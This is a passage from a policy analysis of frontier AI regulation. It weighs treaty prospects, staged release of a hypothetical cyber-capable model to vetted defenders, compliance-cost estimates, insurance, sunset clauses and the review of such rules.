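China presents itself as the champion of multilateral cooperation. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish its World AI Cooperation Organization. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for deeper cooperation on innovation. Some participants thought it was for show and lacked clear commitments, and noted that no Western country had signed. They also observed that China helps other countries build capacity mainly by releasing open models. A binding limit on such releases would therefore reduce China's influence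 as well as its sales, which may help explain why it offers cooperation and not restrictions. Chinese AI law, however, already uses the same categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk as the international safety reports.

The EU has its own binding rules and argues that people won't adopt AI they do not trust, but it has not asked for a binding treaty. Its Geneva statement, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), called for independent evidence, faster sharing of information and preparation across borders, and warned against a race to the bottom. In October, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. If she is right, the EU has less reason to spend political effort on a treaty that others would weaken.

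In Barbados in November, Guterres called for a multilateral framework. At the time, the United States opposed binding rules, China was offering a different organisation and the EU was satisfied with its own law. A treaty on AI releases looks unlikely in the near future. According to Tanner and colleagues, participants in July thought even the UN General Assembly would achieve little unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models.

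### How far a staged release could get

No treaty body could decide on the hypothetical model in time. Governments took 23 months to vote on cannabis, and the rival's model would arrive in six months. A treaty could still work if governments agreed in advance on a category of models and on what must happen to any model in it. For example, a model that completed a full attack on a standard test network in half of its attempts would automatically go to vetted defenders first. Diplomats would then negotiate only the rule, and testers could settle within days whether it applied to a particular model.

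Which countries joined would matter more than how many. In the running case, coordination keeps similar models from the public for 18 months, but only if the rival's government takes part. An agreement between two countries could achieve that if all the leading developers were based in them. A treaty with 186 members would keep similar models from the public for only six months if the rival were based in a country that hadn't joined.

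EU law could already make the recommendation binding, but only within the EU. Suppose, with invented figures, that the EU accounts for 20 per cent of both the benefits and the damage in the running case. If the model were staged in the EU alone for six months, Europeans would lose $7.2 billion of benefits. If every country staged it, Europe would avoid $3.6 billion of ordinary damage. But if only a tenth of the criminals who attack Europe are based there, acting alone would avoid just $0.36 billion, and even those criminals could connect through another country. Restricting an open-weight model in the EU alone would achieve almost nothing, because anyone there could obtain a copy made elsewhere.

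Companies sometimes apply a strict EU rule worldwide because making two versions of a product is expensive. They are much less likely to do this with a rule on release dates, because a developer that runs the model on its own computers can block European customers for six months at little cost and sell to everyone else. European defenders might then lose access too, which would leave Europe worse off than under either a general release or a proper staged release.

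The government of the developer's home country is in a far stronger position, since it can regulate the company's releases everywhere. Many leading American developers are based in California, where SB 53 already provides a modest way to enforce staging. A company must follow the safety framework it publishes, so if it promises there to give defenders early access to dangerous cyber models, breaking that promise is a violation. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, whereas under EU rules a company with a turnover of $50 billion could face a fine of $1.5 billion. If an early general release would earn a company an extra $100 million, the Californian penalty alone would not deter it. A company can also change its framework, provided it publishes the new version and explains the change.

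The US executive order provides much of what a short version of option B would need. Besides the 30 days of early access, it directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing security holes with industry and operators of critical infrastructure. If those operators could use the model during the 30 days, they would get a month's head start. At the running case's monthly rates, this would forgo $6 billion in benefits and avoid $3 billion of ordinary damage. However, the order gives early access to the government, not to defenders, and a developer can refuse.

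The best prospect is therefore a common standard that a few governments write into their own law, beginning with those that host the leading developers. The standard would need to be as precise as a drug schedule, so that a company could tell in advance whether a model was covered. The restriction would also need to expire on a set date unless renewed, as provisional food rules do. An advisory body could draft the definition of covered models and the expiry clause now, and developers could include both in their published frameworks before any legislature acted.

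Such a standard would stop working once a capable developer not bound by it published the weights of an equivalent model. If that happened in month six, keeping the American model from the public any longer would protect hardly anyone, because attackers could download the other one. The law should therefore set the first term at six months and let the regulator extend it only while no equivalent model is publicly available.

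## Limiting the cost of regulation to innovation

A six-month staged release forgoes $36 billion of benefits in the running case, while the forms, tests and audits needed to comply with such a rule might cost the developer a few million dollars. Arguments about AI regulation often concern the few million, because that cost is the easiest to count. A regulator who wants to protect innovation should look at all of these:

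- staff time, tests, audits and legal advice
- what users lose while they wait for a product
- companies and products that never appear
- research that moves to another country

When research moves abroad, the world loses less than the country it leaves. If a laboratory moves from Paris to Toronto and does the same work there, Canada gains the jobs that France loses. The world is worse off only if the work suffers or is no longer covered by a rule that was preventing harm. Moving also does not exempt a laboratory from a rule that covers everyone who serves a market, as Europe's privacy law does.

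### French firms and missing apps

French companies take on extra legal duties when they reach 50 employees, such as setting up a works council and a health and safety committee. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, uses this threshold to measure how regulation affects innovation. The share of firms that innovate falls sharply just below 50 employees. Those firms might differ from others for unrelated reasons, so the paper also examines how firms responded when foreign demand for their exports rose. Firms generally innovated more, but the increase was much smaller among those just below the threshold, apparently because growth would have brought the extra duties.

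Aghion and colleagues fitted a model to these patterns and estimate that the rules reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7 per cent, about as much as a 2.6 per cent tax on profits would, and lower annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 per cent. Their 2021 working paper of the same name put the loss of innovation at 5.4 per cent. The rules discourage only small improvements, because a firm that decides to cross the threshold anyway has a reason to try for something big enough to justify the cost.

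The leading AI developers passed 50 employees long ago, and they would not shrink to avoid an audit. Suppose a rule applies to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which is the threshold in Illinois. Suppose also, using invented figures, that the rule costs a company $3 million a year and the company keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of revenue as profit. The company needs $15 million of extra revenue to cover the cost, so it would gain by staying below the threshold only if its revenue would otherwise be between $500 million and $515 million. A company that doubles its revenue every year passes through that range in about two weeks. The French result is a better guide to companies that grow slowly.

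Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018 and had a much larger measured effect. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. Over a third of the available apps left the store when the law took effect, and the entry of new apps fell by 47.2 per cent.

The apps that left had few users, so consumers lost little. The loss of new apps mattered more, because developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. If they could, they would mostly have dropped the failures, but the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40 per cent, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*. Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumer surplus from apps will eventually be 32 per cent lower, even though people can switch to the apps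 that remain. That figure doesn't include the value of better privacy.

Because the law applied to developers worldwide, the researchers had no good comparison group, and other changes in 2018 may explain part of the fall. However, entry also fell by about half in Apple's store, so a change in Google's own policies is an unlikely explanation. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The survey probably understates the effect, because only developers still in business answered.

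Compliance costs of a few million dollars would not drive out a frontier developer the way the GDPR drove out small apps. But thousands of businesses build products on frontier models. Many of them, like app developers, are small, and nobody knows which will succeed. Regulators should therefore be much more careful about imposing duties on these businesses than on model developers.

### What compliance costs

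Official estimates of the cost of complying with frontier AI rules are rare. The US Department of Commerce made one for a reporting rule it proposed under President Biden, expecting compliance to take up to 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) compares this figure with answers from three language models asked to act as compliance officers. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) does the same for an early version of New York's RAISE Act. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimates the cost of a strict proposal by the European Parliament.

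| Rule | Estimated cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed US reporting rule | 333 hours per company a year | Official estimate, divided among 15 companies |
| Proposed US reporting rule | 280 to 1,140 hours in the first year | Answers from three language models |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 version | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, then 280 to 1,600 a year | Answers from language models |
| European Parliament's 2023 proposal | About €0.8 million to €1.4 million per model | Assumed staff time and fees |

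At $100 an hour, 2,810 hours cost $281,000. Developers spend far more on the models themselves. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the cost of a single frontier training programme in 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars, with forecasts of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027. A one-gigawatt data centre costs almost $40 billion.

None of the estimates in the table is reliable. Three industry groups told the Commerce Department that its estimate of 5,000 hours was far too low. In 2018, the US Government Accountability Office reviewed 200 official paperwork estimates and found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. Language models' estimates are not clearly better, since the models have no experience of complying with rules and their estimates for the same rule differed by a factor of four.

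The Future Society, which wanted stricter rules, calculated that compliance would cost between 0.07 and 1.34 per cent of the investment in a model. It assumed that five extra people would spend at least three months evaluating each model. But it counted the full purchase price of the chips, which a developer can reuse, as part of the investment. Its estimate for GPT-4 was 0.22 per cent, which would rise to about 0.7 per cent if four models shared the hardware. That is still a small share.

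Some estimates are much higher. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites estimates that complying with the EU AI Act could account for up to 17 per cent of the cost of an AI system, and could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system. The higher percentage is plausible for small projects, since €400,000 is about 17 per cent of €2.4 million, but the same amount is only 0.04 per cent of a €1 billion training programme.

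The total cost of a rule depends heavily on how many companies it covers. California's official assessment of its new privacy rules estimates that a first risk assessment would cost $6,768 per business, or $354 million if all 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law had to do one. A frontier AI rule that cost 15 developers $3 million each would total $45 million. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, puts the yearly cost of California's privacy and cybersecurity rules at nearly $16,000 for a small business. *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, 2025) used language models to estimate that a bill on automated decisions would cost individual firms $2 million to $6 million over ten years. Many firms that would pay such sums only use AI, so their costs are a poor argument against rules for the few companies that build frontier models.

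Delay is a much stronger argument against regulation. If paperwork delayed the hypothetical cyber model by an extra week, the loss would be about $1.4 billion, after subtracting the ordinary damage that the delay would avoid. A regulator who wants to reduce the burden should therefore reduce waiting times before reducing the amount of paperwork.

### Can a costly rule kill people?

People with less money spend less on their health and safety, so a rule that makes people poorer can cause deaths. In *Important question*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a US think tank that favours lighter regulation, applies this argument to rules for federal agencies that use AI. The article suggests that every $75 million of lost income causes about one death. At that rate, a $1 billion rule would cause about 13 deaths, and a rule that costs more than $75 million for each life it saves would cause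 more deaths than it prevents.

In CEI's example, a rule that costs $1 billion saves 50 lives after five years. Three-quarters of the money would otherwise have gone into investments that grow by 7 per cent a year, while the income loss that causes one death rises by 2 per cent a year. CEI says that after about ten years the deaths from lost income outweigh the 50 lives saved. But compounding CEI's sums at its stated rates gives only about 19 deaths after ten years, and the deaths reach 50 only after about 33 years.

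The example also includes decades of growth on the lost investment but none of what the 50 survivors would earn and invest. The $75 million figure is an average, and a rule that reduces the income of wealthy shareholders probably causes fewer deaths than one that reduces the wages of poor families. The assumption that most compliance money would have been invested is reasonable for AI developers, who are spending heavily on data centres, but those investments may not all earn 7 per cent.

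CEI is right that analysts too often count what companies spend and ignore how the money would otherwise have been used. Still, its test is easier to pass than an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under CEI's test, a rule passes if it saves lives for less than $75 million each, while the limit is $10 million in an ordinary test that uses the running case's value of a life. Option B's net cost of $18 billion would cause 240 deaths by CEI's measure. The catastrophe would kill 200,000 people, so B would prevent more deaths than it caused if it cut the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.12 percentage points. To break even in money, it would need a cut of 0.36 points. Adding the 240 deaths to the $18 billion would count the same loss of income twice.

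### Can a rule increase adoption?

Supporters of regulation argue that people use AI more when they trust the rules. CSET says that companies that sign the EU's code of practice benefit from greater trust, less paperwork and more legal certainty, but it does not measure the added trust.

The evidence from the app study is ambiguous. Apps launched after the privacy law had more users on average. Janßen and colleagues interpret this as a sign of higher costs, because developers who have to spend more will launch only apps they expect to attract more users. Greater user trust could produce the same pattern. However, they also estimate that total app use will be 30.6 per cent lower in the long run, so any gain in trust was too small to make up for the missing apps.

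Even a small effect could pay for an audit. If an audit led people to use the hypothetical model 1 per cent more, and the extra use was as valuable as the rest, the gain would be $100 million a month. That is far more than any of the compliance estimates above, but it would not come close to covering the cost of six months of restricted access. Researchers could test whether audits have this effect by telling randomly chosen businesses that a model had passed an independent audit and recording how many bought access.

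### Deciding whom to cover

Illinois has the first US law that requires independent audits of frontier developers. The governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and the audits apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The audits begin in January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

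Revenue shows which companies can afford an audit, but it is a poor measure of danger. A start-up with $2 billion from investors and no sales could release a very capable model without an audit, although it would still have to report serious incidents. Even with a better threshold, a company could make its audit easier to pass by promising less. The audits check whether companies follow their own safety standards, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out. The developer also hires the auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) discusses the risks of having the audited company pay, along with some alternatives.

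The EU AI Act's training-compute threshold would cover a well-funded start-up with no customers, but developers can often get the same capability with less compute a year later. They can also design a model to stay just under the threshold. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) uses "avoision" to mean getting around the Act's requirements while obeying its letter, and argues that high compliance costs make this more attractive. Developers would gain less by staying under the threshold if crossing it triggered only a short capability test instead of the full set of duties.

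Capability tests come closest to measuring the danger itself, but if a high score brings costly duties, a developer has a reason not to test its model thoroughly. Using an outside tester with a fixed minimum budget of time and computing would reduce this problem. The regulator could require such a test only for models above a modest computing threshold, so that thousands of small developers would not have to pay for tests their models would obviously pass.

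Regulators also need to decide how to treat businesses that modify someone else's model. According to Rinehart, the early RAISE bill also applied to models built on the ones it covered. Covering every such model would burden many small businesses, but exempting them all would also exempt a company that removed the safeguards from an open model and published the result. It would be better to cover only changes that weaken safeguards or substantially increase a dangerous capability.

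### Trials, shared tests and insurance

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries a product with a limited number of users under a regulator's supervision, often with some of the usual rules relaxed. Option B is similar, since vetted defenders use the model while others study the results. Careful companies may be more likely to volunteer, so a successful trial would be weak evidence of how the rest of the industry would behave. Participants may also get months of access to customers that their competitors can't reach. The regulator should publish the entry conditions and results, and reserve places for small firms.

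Recognising another jurisdiction's tests saves time as well as money. If three countries tested the hypothetical model one after another for a month each, and nobody could use it during that time, the net cost would be $18 billion before counting catastrophes. One month of testing that all three accepted would cost $6 billion. The US state laws are already similar enough to allow some recognition. DLA Piper (2026) finds that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois differ little apart from the Illinois audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Illinois will also designate federal rules at least as strict as its own, so that complying with them can satisfy the state's requirements.

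A US federal discussion draft from June 2026 would go further than recognizing shared test results, by overriding certain state AI laws while requiring audits nationally (DLA Piper's *US Federal*). That would reduce duplication more, but if Congress later weakened the federal rule, the overridden state laws might no longer be there to replace it. Recognition keeps those laws available, but it can still fail if companies choose the most lenient tester or if the test misses local dangers, such as unsafe answers in a language the testers don't speak. A country should therefore accept the shared results and add only the tests that concern its own population.

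Mandatory insurance could replace some detailed rules, because riskier developers would pay higher premiums. Consider a hypothetical developer worth $5 billion with a 0.36 per cent chance each year of causing the $5 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $18 billion a year, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is at most $18 million. If the law required $20 billion of cover, a premium matching the risk would be $72 million a year. Security improvements that halved the risk would then save the company $36 million a year in premiums, compared with at most $9 million in expected losses without insurance.

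Regulation by insurance works only if the insurer can tell which companies are safer. Insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else pays for its accidents. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm when the insurer's monitoring and pricing more than make up for this. Critics have found insurers that underpriced policies to win customers, or encouraged companies to comply superficially and hide information. Trout therefore prefers requiring insurance only for catastrophes, with one specialised insurer for the few major developers, ideally one they own together. He would not let a developer insure itself through a company it owns alone. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, which did not fund his research but could benefit from such a requirement.

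Having to pay $72 million a year could keep a new developer out of the market, which would hinder innovation considerably. Yet $20 billion of insurance cover would pay for only 0.4 per cent of the damage. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, a report on the website of the Institute for Law & AI, recommends larger punitive damages for catastrophic risks that nobody can insure. A court could impose them after a smaller accident that might easily have become a disaster, while the company still had money to pay.

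### Postponing rules and letting them expire

In July 2026, the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The duties had been due in August 2026 for most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and in August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, delays of 16 and 12 months.

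Paying a €400,000 compliance bill 16 months later saves a company only about €25,000 at 5 per cent interest. A delay is worth more if the duties improve in the meantime, or if regulators use the time to explain them, because a company that misreads its duties may have to redo the work. But a delay alone may not bring back many of the products that companies were discouraged from launching. App developers launched fewer apps even before the privacy law took effect, because they knew it was coming.

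The postponement allows another 12 to 16 months of whatever harm the duties would have prevented, which nobody has measured well. Companies that prepared early lose part of their advantage over those that did not, and next time they may wait to see whether the deadline moves. The postponement didn't affect the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models, so we can learn little from it about the downsides of delaying frontier rules.

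An expiry date makes a legislature decide whether a rule is still worth having. According to a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, Congress has let four of the seven parts of the Korean War-era US Defense Production Act lapse, but has renewed the rest many times and repeatedly widened the meaning of "national defense". A useful rule can also expire because legislators are too busy or too divided to renew it. Letting the regulator extend a staged release avoids that problem.

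### When an agency has to show that benefits exceed costs

US federal agencies must estimate the costs and benefits of their largest rules, and a White House office reviews the estimates. Companies can then challenge the final rule in court as "arbitrary and capricious". For frontier AI, this process could block a good rule because its costs are easier to count than its benefits. An agency that proposed option B could estimate that the benefits users would lose exceed the ordinary damage they would avoid by $18 billion. If it left out the catastrophe because nobody knows the probability, the rule would look like a waste of $18 billion.

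The reviewers could ask the agency to weaken or withdraw the rule. An administration that opposed the rule would have a respectable reason to ask for this, while one that wanted it might accept a much weaker analysis. Courts are probably a smaller obstacle. They usually ask whether the agency gave sensible reasons, and one upheld a rule intended to help prevent financial crises even though the agency had not quantified the benefit of the data it would collect.

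Break-even analysis lets an agency report how effective a rule must be to justify its cost, instead of leaving its benefits blank. The agency could report that option B needs to lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.36 percentage points and explain why experts think it would. Reporting rules need to achieve far less to break even. At $100 an hour, the Commerce Department's 5,000 hours cost $500,000 a year, which would pay for itself by lowering the yearly probability of a $5 trillion catastrophe by one in ten million. A cost-benefit requirement therefore favours rules that collect information over rules that restrict releases. Adopting the information rules first is sensible if the information arrives in time, and agencies can then use it to estimate the benefits of stricter rules.

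The same standard should apply to repeal. An agency that removes a safety rule because nobody can quantify its benefits has not shown that those benefits are small.

### Reviewing a staged release

The regulator should publish its review plan before the restriction begins, so that neither the developer nor its critics can choose the test after seeing the results. For the hypothetical model, it could look like this:

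| When | What to measure | Loosen the rule if | Tighten the rule if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every month | Models available to the public | An equivalent model appears: end the restriction | No reason to tighten |
| Every month | Stolen logins and misuse by vetted users | Vetting prevents more than 75% of the added damage: admit more organisations | The share falls towards 50%: suspend the weakest accounts and admit nobody new |
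| Month 2 | Waiting times, and benefits kept by vetted users | Users keep less than 40% of the benefits: vet applicants faster | No reason to tighten |
| Month 3 | How much the model raises an attack's chance of success | It stays close to 2.0%, the rate with existing tools | It reaches 2.4% or more |
| Month 5 | Repairs installed, and the risk that another month would remove | The reduction is too small to justify the cost: let the rule expire | The reduction is large enough: extend for one month |

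The month 3 result changes how much evidence the regulator needs in month 5. At the expected success rate of 2.2 per cent, another month of restriction costs a net $3 billion, so it must lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.06 percentage points to be justified. If the rate is 2.4 per cent, the restriction prevents more ordinary damage, and a reduction of about 0.03 points is enough. If the rate is 2.0 per cent, the required reduction is about 0.09 points.

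Illinois's SB 315 already requires developers to report some of the data. Large developers must give the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and frontier developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours (Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026)). The regulator would have to collect the rest, including waiting times and the number of runs behind each incident report.

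The regulator would also need a comparison, because attacks may rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the model. If more organisations qualify for access than the developer can admit at once, the regulator could choose at random which to admit first. It could then compare the repairs and losses of those organisations with those of organisations still waiting, to see how much defenders gain from the model. Experts would still have to judge how much the restriction reduces the risk of catastrophe, because the comparison would not measure that.

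After two years, someone other than the regulator should review the law. They could check the original estimate of compliance hours against the hours companies actually spent, and look for a cluster of developers just below the threshold, as economists did with firms in France. If queues for testing were long, more testers would be needed. If developers were clustered below the threshold, duties should increase gradually with size. If developers under the threshold were releasing models as dangerous as those above it, the law should cover them too, even if that made it more expensive.
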